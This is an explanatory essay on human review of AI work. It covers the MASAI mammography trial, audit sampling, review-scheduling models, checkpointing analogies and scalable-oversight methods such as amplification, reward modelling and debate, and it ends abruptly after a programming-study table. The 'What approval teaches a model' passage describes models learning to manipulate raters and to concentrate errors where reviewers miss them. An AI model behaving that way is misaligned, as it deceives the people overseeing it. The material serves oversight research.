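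The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination with a score from 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10 (7.2% of the total). The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious places in the image, but the radiologists had instructions to turn the marks on only after reading the image themselves.

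| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that proved to be false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. An earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

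The final results concern *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower with AI support than under double reading. The trial aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher. It met that aim, since the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, but it did not establish a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

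AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but by these rates it led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. A later screening round might have found many of them at a larger size, which would make early detection valuable, but some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity rises with every additional cancer found at screening, whether or not that cancer would have done harm.

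The trial supports using a score to decide which images need a second reader, which is safer than using one to decide whether anyone looks at all. At least one person still read every woman's images. The trial can't separate the effect of selecting cases from the effect of showing readers the scores and marks. Removing second readers is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the increase probably came from the scores and marks.

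The system labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them, so they were not simply following the system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and a less experienced group might have dismissed fewer findings.

Radiologists quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) note that the trial covered only one round of screening and that in the United States a single radiologist typically reads each mammogram. A clinic that works this way would have no second readings to eliminate.

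### Errors that the signal misses

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening, the version of the AI system used in the MASAI trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible in the images, so a low score was not always a mistake. Still, cancers that are hard for radiologists to see are also less likely to get the score that brings in a second radiologist.

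A signal can weaken unnoticed when the kind of case changes. The MASAI system's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial only 7.2% received a 10. A small mismatch may do little more than change the workload, but a larger one can hide errors. Suppose the translation agency takes on legal contracts, and its flag now catches 50 of 100 wrong segments instead of 90, with the same 180 false alarms. The reviewer's queue shrinks from 270 segments to 230 and she finds fewer errors in it, so the machine seems to her to have improved, although it now misses 50 errors instead of ten.

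The agency can detect the change by auditing a random sample of unflagged segments. Before the change, 1.4% of unflagged segments were wrong, and after it 6.5% were. If a reviewer checks 50 of them from each of 20 texts, her sample of 1,000 will contain about 14 errors before the change and 65 after it. She would see the difference even if she missed one error in five. A smaller audit reveals less, since 50 segments from the original manual have only about an even chance of including any of its ten unseen errors.

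A clean audit shows only that errors are probably rare. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 segments would contain no errors about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 segments can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided she would have recognised any errors.

The repairs alone justify auditing an unflagged segment only if an error wastes more than 91 minutes. The reason to audit is to learn how well the flag works, which affects every later decision about what to review. The agency can also get more from the same effort by combining human judgements with automatic ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) studies one way to do this, called prediction-powered evaluation. The agency starts with an estimate based on the software's predictions for all the segments, then corrects it by the average gap between prediction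 and human verdict in a random sample.

For the original manual, the software would predict a 33% chance of error for each flagged segment and 1.4% for each of the others. With those predictions, the agency could estimate the overall error rate in a large body of similar text with about 22% fewer human judgements. If the predictions became wrong after the move to contracts, the estimate would be less precise, but the correction would still keep it right on average.

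To keep reviewers looking carefully during an audit, the agency can mix the audited segments with the flagged ones without saying which are which. A reviewer who knows that a batch was not flagged has little reason to look hard for the one segment in 73 that is wrong. In the MASAI trial, radiologists could see the risk scores, partly so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images. In an audit, the same knowledge could lead reviewers to miss the errors they are meant to find.

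## Calculating how to space a limited number of reviews

An office can use flags to sort similar cases, but not to decide when to review a single long piece of work. The housing report has ten stages, from interpreting the request to publication. If the economist has time for three reviews, she can place them in 120 ways. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat choosing an oversight schedule as a mathematical problem and work out which schedules are best.

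### Drift, revision and reading

In the model, an agent works through *T* stages and a person reviews the work after *K* of them. The ideal result at each stage depends on what the person wants, which the agent can only guess. The longer the agent works without a review, the worse it guesses. In the simplest version, the expected squared error is one unit at the first stage after a review, two at the second, three at the third, and so on.

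A review multiplies the error of the stages since the previous review by a *revision factor*, *κ*, between 0 and 1. If *κ* is 0.5, half of the error remains. The agent also learns from the review what the person wants, so the error at the next stage starts again from one unit. Stages after the last review keep their full error. Each review takes effort proportional to the amount of work that exists by then, because the person reads the whole draft.

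Let the reviews come after stages *s*₁ to *s*_*K*. Let *d*₀ be the number of stages up to the first review, *d*₁ the number from the first review to the second, and so on, with *d*_*K* the number left after the last review. The best schedule minimises

*κ* Σ *d*_*j*(*d*_*j* + 1)/2 + *d*_*K*(*d*_*K* + 1)/2 + *η* Σ *s*_*k*,

where the first sum runs over the *K* gaps that end in a review. The first term is the error left in the reviewed stages, the second is the error in the unreviewed ones, and the third is the cost of reading. The *cost ratio*, *η*, compares the cost of reading one stage's work with the error that one more stage adds.

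### Three results about the gaps

If we ignore the effort of reading, the best schedule has nearly equal gaps. A gap of four stages produces 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of error before revision. Splitting it into one stage and three reduces the total to 7, and an even split reduces it to 6. Luo and Ding prove that the reviewed gaps in the best schedule never differ by more than one stage. For ten stages, three reviews and *κ* = 0.5, the reviews come after stages 3, 6 and 9. The stretch after the last review is shorter because nobody corrects the errors made there.

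If later reviews take more effort, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter as the work goes on. This is the "nonuniformity principle" of the title. Suppose the economist reviews the report after stages 4, 5 and 8, so that the gaps are 4, 1 and 3. If she swaps the first two gaps, the reviews come after stages 1, 5 and 8. The total error stays the same, because the error from a gap depends only on its length, but she now reads one stage at the first review instead of four. The same swap improves any schedule with a longer gap before a shorter one. The rule does not cover the stretch after the last review, which may be longer or shorter than the others.

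If the effort of reading rises steeply enough, all the reviews belong at the very beginning. Suppose the economist reviews the first three stages and considers postponing the third review by one stage. This would shorten the unreviewed stretch from seven stages to six, removing 7 units of error, but the extra reviewed stage would add back 2*κ*, or 1 unit. She should not wait if the effort of reading one more stage outweighs the net gain of 6 units.

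### One run of the algorithm

Luo and Ding's algorithm starts with the shortest possible gaps, here 1, 1 and 1 with nothing after the last review, and adds the remaining seven stages one at a time. Each stage goes wherever it raises the total least. Lengthening a reviewed gap costs

*κ*(*d*_*j* + 1) + *η*(*K* − *j*),

because the new stage lies *d*_*j* + 1 stages from the previous review, and all the *K* − *j* reviews still to come have one more stage to read. Lengthening the final stretch costs *d*_*K* + 1. The table shows the run for *κ* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.6.

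| Step | Cost of lengthening gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Final stretch | Gaps afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | **1.0** | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | **1.6** | 2.0 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | **2.0** | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | **2.1** | 3.0 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 3, 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.7 | **2.6** | 3.0 | 1, 2, 4, 2 |
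| 7 | 2.8 | **2.7** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |

The reviews come after stages 1, 4 and 8. In the housing report, the economist would check how the agent understood the request, then the extracted figures, then the draft with its charts and references. Choosing the place that adds least to the total each time never leads to a mistake later, because lengthening a gap adds more as the gap grows.

The same procedure puts the reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 when *η* = 0.2, and after stages 1, 2 and 3 when *η* is above 6. The next table gives the totals for these and other schedules at the two lower cost ratios.

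| Reviews after stages | Error left | Stages read, counting repeats | Total at *η* = 0.2 | Total at *η* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 6, 9 | 10.0 | 18 | 13.6 | 20.8 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10.5 | 15 | **13.5** | 19.5 |
| 1, 4, 8 | 11.5 | 13 | 14.1 | **19.3** |
| 7, 8, 9 | 16.0 | 24 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 29.5 | 6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| None | 55.0 | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The three sensible schedules perform almost equally well. At *η* = 0.6, the best one beats reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 by only 1%, so the office loses little by misjudging the cost ratio. Bunching the reviews at either end, however, causes large losses.

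The schedule for steep costs is odd because the model requires exactly three reviews, even when they are not worth having. At *η* = 6, reviewing the first three stages gives a total of 65.5, which is worse than 55 with no review or 49 with a single review after stage 3. At such costs, an office should reduce the number of reviews before it considers moving them. Luo and Ding suggest that later research let the number of reviews vary.

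The model also treats an error in the published report like an error in a draft. If the office wants a person to check the report just before publication, it can set one review after stage 9 and calculate where to put the other two. At *η* = 0.6, they come after stages 2 and 5, and the total rises by about 4%, from 19.3 to 20.1. The harm from a single embarrassing correction could easily outweigh that increase.

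### Early because it is cheaper

In this model, the reviews move earlier only because there is less to read at that point. The nonuniformity principle does not imply that agents make most of their mistakes early, since the agent's work drifts as fast after stage 8 as after stage 1. Researchers have found early errors in failed runs, which may be another reason to check early, but the proof does not rely on that finding.

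Luo and Ding also suggest that early feedback quickly narrows down what the person might want, but their proof does not use this intuition. Their model treats the initial instructions as a review, so the agent starts out knowing exactly what the person wants and gradually loses track. A vague request would make the first review more valuable than the formula implies. If the economist asks for "a report on housing costs" but means mortgages, an early review is probably worthwhile however long the reading takes.

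The result also depends on the assumption that she rereads everything. In the formula, rereading a stage takes as much work as reading it the first time but improves nothing, because the revision factor doesn't change with the number of readings. If she reads only what is new, she reads each stage up to the last review once, however she spaces the reviews. She then has no reason to put short gaps first, and the reviewed gaps become nearly equal again. At *η* = 0.6, the best schedule changes from reviews after stages 1, 4 and 8 to reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8. Reviews after stages 3, 5 and 8 or stages 3, 6 and 8 are equally good.

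The right assumption depends on the work. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had to reread code after each correction. An editor may also need to reread the beginning of an argument to judge its end. But if the agent has locked the table of rents since the last review, the economist has no reason to read it again.

### Two experiments with simulated reviewers

Luo and Ding tested five schedules with three reviews each, and one with none, on two ten-stage tasks. In the first task, an agent used only a research paper's title and abstract to write the paper's "related work" section, which describes earlier studies. The researchers used 40 papers accepted for a 2026 machine-learning conference. A second language model played the human reviewer. It had each paper's actual related work section, and told the agent what to revise and how to continue. It also scored the final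 drafts from 1 to 10 for coverage and factual accuracy.

In the second task, an agent built ten web pages, section by section. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the reviewer, working from a document describing the intended design and a screenshot of the page so far. It also judged how well the finished pages matched that design and how clear their layout was. The table gives mean quality with standard errors, and the amount of reading required.

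| Schedule | Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Tokens read | Web pages: quality | Stages read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip | None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| Burst-Early | 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| Tilt-Early | 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| Spread | 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| Uniform | 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
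| Burst-Late | 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

Luo and Ding call a schedule efficient if it gives the best balance between quality and the amount of reading, for some weighting of the two. Burst-Early and Spread were efficient for related work, and Burst-Early and Tilt-Early were efficient for web pages. In all three schedules, the gaps between reviews never shrink, and Luo and Ding conclude that the results agree with the theory.

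The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five schedules satisfy the theorem. Even Uniform does, with gaps of 2, 3 and 3, and the algorithm outputs it when *κ* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.2. Only Burst-Late violates the theorem. It has the highest reading cost by construction, so it could have counted as efficient only by achieving the best quality, which it missed by 0.01 points in the first study.

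All five schedules beat Skip's related-work score by at least 0.9 points, which shows that review helps. The timing of review made no clear difference, since the five scores lie within 0.20 points of one another and each has a standard error between 0.12 and 0.18. Every schedule used the same 40 papers, so a paper-by-paper comparison might reveal a difference that can't be seen from the separate standard errors. On these figures, though, an office could probably choose the cheapest schedule without noticing a loss of quality.

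Timing did matter for the web pages. Tilt-Early scored about 1.5 points more than Burst-Early and 1.2 more than Burst-Late, differences of roughly 4 and 3.5 standard errors respectively. This fits the model's penalty for long stretches without review at the beginning or end. The order of the three middle schedules fits less well. In the simplest version of the model, Uniform leaves less error than Tilt-Early whatever the revision factor, but its pages scored slightly lower. That difference is small enough to be chance, particularly with ten tasks.

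Luo and Ding also report that their algorithm returns Spread when *κ* = 0.2 and *η* = 0.4, and Tilt-Early when *κ* = 0.7 and *η* = 1.3. But they looked for values that produce the schedules already found to be efficient. A proper test would be to measure how much a review improves the work and how long the review takes, and then predict the best schedule before trying it.

Both experiments provide little evidence about human attention, because the reviewers were language models, which don't get bored on the third reading, and nobody measured how long a review took. The researchers set the effort of a review equal to the length of the draft or the number of the stage, so they assumed that later reviews take more effort and did not test it. Each simulated human also had a written answer key, and in each study the same model gave both the feedback and the marks. Agents that followed the feedback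 may therefore have scored well partly because they had learned that model's preferences.

### A schedule tested on people

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a different model and tested it with 48 people. They first watched eight users of commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, the users usually read the record from the start, found the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

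Their model adds up the time this takes. The person needs some seconds to confirm the work at a checkpoint. If there is an error, she inspects the steps one by one from the last verified step to the first wrong one, and the agent then redoes everything from there. Once she has verified a step, she never looks at the earlier ones again. The program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every possible starting point. This determines both the number of checks and their positions.

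The participants supervised a simulated agent that took 8 to 16 steps to fill a shopping cart, edit images or play a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a check only at the end. The calculated checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Individual confirmations also took 38% less time, because people had only the most recent steps to consider.

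| Where the error was | Change in total time with the calculated checks |
| --- | --- |
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Checks during the run save time when an error comes early, because the agent has less work to redo. When the error comes late, the person spends time on earlier checks that find nothing. The 13.5% average saving depends on the mix of early and late errors the researchers chose, and would be larger for an agent that mostly goes wrong at the start. More than three quarters of the measured time was spent waiting for the agent, so a person who does something else meanwhile would save less than these figures suggest.

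The experiment compared several checks with one, so it shows that people benefit from checks during the run, but not that these were the best places for them. Zhou and colleagues tested placement in simulations by comparing their calculated schedules with random ones, in which every step had the same chance of becoming a checkpoint. When that chance was set to the best value for each task, the random schedules took only slightly longer. Getting the number of checks about right seems to matter more than their exact position, as it did in the ten-stage example.

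In other simulations, when confirmation time rose gradually from 5 seconds at the first of 16 steps to 12.5 at the last, the gaps between checks widened towards the end, consistent with Luo and Ding's theorem. When the agent was 90% reliable for five steps, 75% for the next four and 95% for the rest, the checks clustered around the four weak steps. An office that knows where its agent tends to fail can therefore have a good reason to review late, which a rule based only on reading time would not take into account.

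### Inspection on production lines

Manufacturers faced the question of where to check work decades before AI agents existed. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, considered a product that passes through a series of stages, and let both the inspection points and the share of items inspected at each point vary. For defects that make an item worthless, they proved that the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item at a given point or none, as Trippi (1968) states the result in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, found conditions under which this also holds when the factory replaces defective items with good ones.

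This is because costs rise in proportion to the number of items. The test for reviewing a single case therefore gives the same result for every item at a given point, as it did when the translation agency had no flag.

The factory then only has to choose the points, which White treats as a problem of finding the shortest route. Each possible inspection point is like a town on a map, and the length of the road from one town to another is the cost of running the line between those two points with no inspection until the second. The shortest route from the first stage to the last passes through the points where the factory should inspect. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* applies this method to a line where each stage produces defects independently at a known rate. Zhou and colleagues solve their scheduling problem in essentially the same way.

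In Trippi's version, inspectors test only for defects that may have arisen since the previous inspection. Zhou and colleagues' users also check this way, but Luo and Ding's reviewer does not. Trippi gives reasons for inspecting early that don't depend on the length of the inspection. Further work on an item that is already worthless is wasted, and a fault that is easy to test for may become impossible to test for once the factory closes the outer casing. Similarly, a wrong rent is easier to see in a table of figures than in a finished chart. Trippi also found that the total cost rose little when the inspection points were somewhat misplaced.

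His model assumes that inspectors never miss a defect. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, dropped that assumption and found that the best policy becomes less simple. At each stage there is usually, but not always, one range of conditions in which the factory should inspect and another in which it should not.

### How often to save a computation

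Operators of large computers had a similar problem in deciding how often to save a program's state, which programmers call a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a failure. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young complained that people were using rules of thumb with no substantial justification, and derived a formula that approximates the best interval between saves.

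Let *S* be the time it takes to save the state, *F* the average time between failures and *I* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share *S*/*I* of the running time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so failures take up about *I*/(2*F*). Young's own derivation is longer and uses the exact distribution of failures, but after he drops small terms it leads to the same place. The sum of the two losses is smallest when

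*I* = √(2*SF*).

At a computer installation Young knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came nearly 15 hours apart, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. Researchers and practitioners still use the formula fifty years later, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

The square root carries over to human review surprisingly well. Suppose a person needs *c* seconds to confirm the work, each step goes wrong with probability *q*, and it takes *a* seconds to inspect a step and *b* seconds to redo it. An error somewhere in an interval of *g* steps then costs about half an interval of inspection and half an interval of repetition, so the best interval is roughly

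*g* = √(2*c*/(*q*(*a* + *b*))).

In Zhou and colleagues' simulated image-editing task, confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspection 3 and repetition 10, and 9% of steps go wrong. The formula gives a check about every four steps. A calculation using their full costs for a long task also gives four. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors still needs half as many checks.

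Young's intervals are equal because his model assumes that failures are equally likely at every moment and that every save takes the same time. Luo and Ding's are equal for the same reason when reading takes no effort. In *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem* (1983), Toueg and Babaoğlu objected that saving time is not constant, since a program may have far more data to save at some points than at others. They divided a computation into tasks, assigned a saving time to each boundary between tasks, and wrote a program that finds the saving points that minimize the expected total running time. Luo and Ding's model is similar in that the effort of reading rises with position, though their reviewer also has to improve the work she reads.

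### Which assumptions survive the move to agents

In all of these calculations, each check limits how far a fault can spread but uses resources. The same is true when an economist reviews an agent's report, although several details of the calculations don't apply there.

| Assumption | Production line | Saved computation | An agent's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults arise independently | Usually | Yes | Often not, because one error can cause others |
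| Somebody notices the fault | Always, in the early models | At once | Sometimes not even at a checkpoint |
| A check costs the same everywhere | Not necessarily | Yes, for Young | Only if the reviewer reads equal amounts of new work |
| The rate of faults is known | Yes | Yes, from past failures | Rarely |

The second row makes the largest difference. When a computer crashes, the operators know it, and they only need the saved state to be sound. An agent that has misread a rent carries on working, so a saved copy of its work includes the error. In the early factory models, an inspection certifies that everything so far is good, which a human review cannot guarantee. In 5 of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct itself later. If a reviewer passes a wrong rent after stage 4 and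 then reads only new work, she won't get another chance to catch it.

Luo and Ding's revision factor allows for imperfect review, but it spreads the remaining error evenly over everything the person has read. It might leave half the expected error in every stage, which doesn't describe a report where most figures are perfect and one is badly wrong. The factor also stays the same from the first review to the last, so the model leaves out fatigue. The all-or-none rule for inspection leaves it out too, because it assumes that the five-hundredth check of the day catches as much as the first.

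Error rates are hard to know because agents and tasks keep changing. Zhou and colleagues propose starting from published test results and adjusting the estimate for each kind of step as the agent succeeds or fails. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts with many tasks, a fixed budget for human validation and no knowledge of how reliable the AI system is on each task. The algorithm learns from the results where further checks are most useful, instead of following a fixed plan. This suits an office with 500 local reports, which can find out from the first fifty that its agent often gets annual rents wrong, but an office with one report has to choose its three stages in advance.

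## Breaking a task into parts that a person can judge

The calculations for spacing reviews assume that a reviewer has a fair chance of recognising an error. An economist can tell whether one rent is monthly or annual, but she can't tell just by reading whether a report that draws on hundreds of such figures is right, wherever the checkpoint is placed. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot readily judge unaided. Many of its methods divide a task until some pieces are small enough for a person to judge, and direct the reviewer's effort to those pieces. Researchers designed most of these methods for training, where the reviewer's judgement also shapes the system's later behaviour.

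### What approval teaches a model

Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting it to produce more of what they prefer. This works for a one-page summary because people can read the page. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. People's immediate judgements of the designs may be poor, and waiting to see how a system performs takes about ten years. Developers therefore tend to use a substitute, such as users' satisfaction ratings, and a model trained hard on those ratings may learn to manipulate users into giving high ones.

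A careful and honest rater can also mislead training if she sees only some of the errors. Suppose that 100 reports contain ten arithmetic slips, which she always catches, and ten misread units, which she never does. If training removes nine tenths of the errors she penalises and none of the others, one slip and ten misread units remain. The reports have improved, but she now catches one error in eleven instead of one in two. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as "optimisation pressure", which concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If raters also liked the striking numbers that misread units produce, training would make misread units more common.

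### Amplification: asking smaller questions

Suppose the housing office wants to know the average monthly rent in 512 towns. The true rent is €800 in each, but the source for one town gives it as €9,600 a year, and the AI system reads that as a monthly figure. The average comes out at €817, which looks plausible.

Christiano and colleagues propose *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of the current model, and the model then learns to give that answer directly. The economist begins with questions about single towns. The model can't help at first, so she opens the source herself, notices that the rent is annual, and answers €800. The model learns from many such answers. For a group of eight towns, she asks the model for the rent in each and averages the replies, and the model learns to answer questions about groups. She then handles 64 towns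 by asking about eight groups, and all 512 by asking for eight averages of 64 towns each.

The person never looks at more than eight numbers at once. She decides which smaller questions to ask and how to combine the answers, such as whether a large town should count for more than a small one. There is no answer key for that choice, so the model has to learn it from what she does. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she asks questions and combines the answers. It takes over most of the work, while she keeps supplying new examples.

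The division also affects how visible an error is. If the model misreads the annual rent for one town, its answer for that town is €9,600, and the average is €1,900 for the group of eight towns, €938 for 64 towns and €817 for all 512. She would almost certainly notice the error in the single town's figure, but would be unlikely to find it from the average for all 512.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. It learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. For each puzzle, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 example steps of dividing and combining, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the dividing instead of a person, so the experiment did not show whether people can divide real tasks well, as they acknowledge.

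### Recursive reward modelling: help for the person who rates

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) starts from a different arrangement, in which a person rates an agent's finished results. A *reward model* learns to predict her ratings, and the agent learns to produce results that the model predicts she will rate highly. In *recursive reward modeling*, she rates results with help from assistants that she trained earlier in the same way on simpler tasks.

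In the housing example, the agent writes the whole report, including the average of €817. An assistant sets each rent beside the passage it came from and lists the rents that differ most from the others. The economist sees the report and the list, opens the source for the €9,600 figure and gives the report a low rating. When she trained the assistant, she only had to judge whether the passages it showed supported the figures. For an agent that writes novels, the paper describes hypothetical assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.

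The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that each assistant's job is simpler than the agent's. The assessment also has to cover everything that matters, because the agent could do anything with the parts that nobody assesses. If no assistant checks which towns the report includes, the agent can leave out those whose rents are hard to find. The paper suggests that one agent propose what to assess and another point out omissions. It leaves open whether an assistant's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the agents it helps to train.

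### Debate: following one disputed point

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) have two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Both systems see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

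Suppose Alice claims that the average rent is €817, and Bob claims that it is €800. Alice has to give the total for the first 256 towns and the total for the rest. The economist checks that they add up to Alice's overall total. Bob names the half that he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After nine splits, a single town is left. The economist opens its source and sees that Alice's figure of €9,600 is the annual rent rather than the monthly rent. She has checked nine sums and one source instead of 512 sources. If Alice had been right, Bob would have found no wrong half to name. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many primes are below some enormous number, with a judge who can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime.

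A debate can be short because it follows only one of the many possible lines of argument. The judge relies on the losing side having chosen its best line. This depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think should be tested by experiment.

They also describe the theoretical reach of debate. Let *H* be a judge who can make only quick checks, *q* the question, *x* Alice's statement and *y* Bob's reply. Alice wins a debate of two statements if

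∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if she can say something that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". A judge who checks a single answer without a debate can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect play and enough statements, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and don't expect trained systems to get that far.

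"AI Safety via Debate" reports one formal experiment, in which programs acted as both the judge and the players. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two players who saw the whole digit took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true label and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from a debate, the true label won 88.9% of the time. That figure dropped to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to commit to one false label in advance, which is a good reason to make each side state its answer before it argues. Unlike an AI system, which can misquote a source, the players could not lie about a pixel.

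| Method | What the person sees | What she decides | What she relies on for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated amplification | A question and the model's answers to her smaller questions | What to ask and how to combine the answers | What the model learned from her earlier answers |
| Recursive reward modelling | The result, with summaries and checks by assistants | How good the result is | Assistants that she trained on simpler jobs |
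| Debate | Two answers and one line of argument | Which side wins | An opponent able to find the weak point |

In all three methods, another model can learn to predict the person's decisions and make most of them for her. She then judges only a sample of cases, and the model repeats any bad habit in those judgments across the rest.

### A novel in two hundred passages

In an early test, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*) trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise whole novels, a task that takes people many hours. A simple program divided each book into passages, about 200 on average. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book, usually after three rounds of combining.

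People gave feedback on one summary at a time. They read the text the model had to summarise, either a passage or a string of earlier summaries, and then wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two. They didn't need to read the book. Reading a whole novel took more than twelve hours and summarising it took another hour, over fifty times as long as one of these small tasks. The researchers estimated that the time spent on 100,000 small judgements would have been enough to summarise at most 2,000 books.

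For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir didn't mention his presidency.

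The summaries of whole books also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up as the model combines summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Reviewers had instructions to judge each summary only against the text it directly summarized, so a person judging the next summary up would have read about a marriage proposal and had good reason to want it included. Wu and colleagues think that letting reviewers consult the original text might have helped.

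Important events can also be lost as summaries are combined. If each step keeps an important event 90% of the time, the event has only about a 66% chance of remaining after a passage summary and three rounds of combining. Information can be lost even when every step is sound. A growing resentment between two characters may appear only in details too small for any chapter summary, and a clue in a mystery may seem trivial until the last page.

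Feedback on the higher-level summaries helped little. A model trained only to summarize the first passages of each book and combine those summaries once did about as well as one trained on every level. One possible reason is that people agreed less with each other when they worked from incoherent summaries. The researchers had therefore started with the passage summaries and moved up only when those looked good enough.

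### Dividing a program for the person who repairs it

Wu and colleagues used most of their feedback to train the model. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether dividing a finished piece of work helps people correct it. They took 30 contest problems for which GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, had written faulty programs. GPT-4 then rewrote each program as a set of smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose, without changing what the program did. Eleven expert programmers and 19 non-experts looked for the faults, spending a total of 177 hours on the study.

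| | Programs fully repaired: original version | Divided version | Gain in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |

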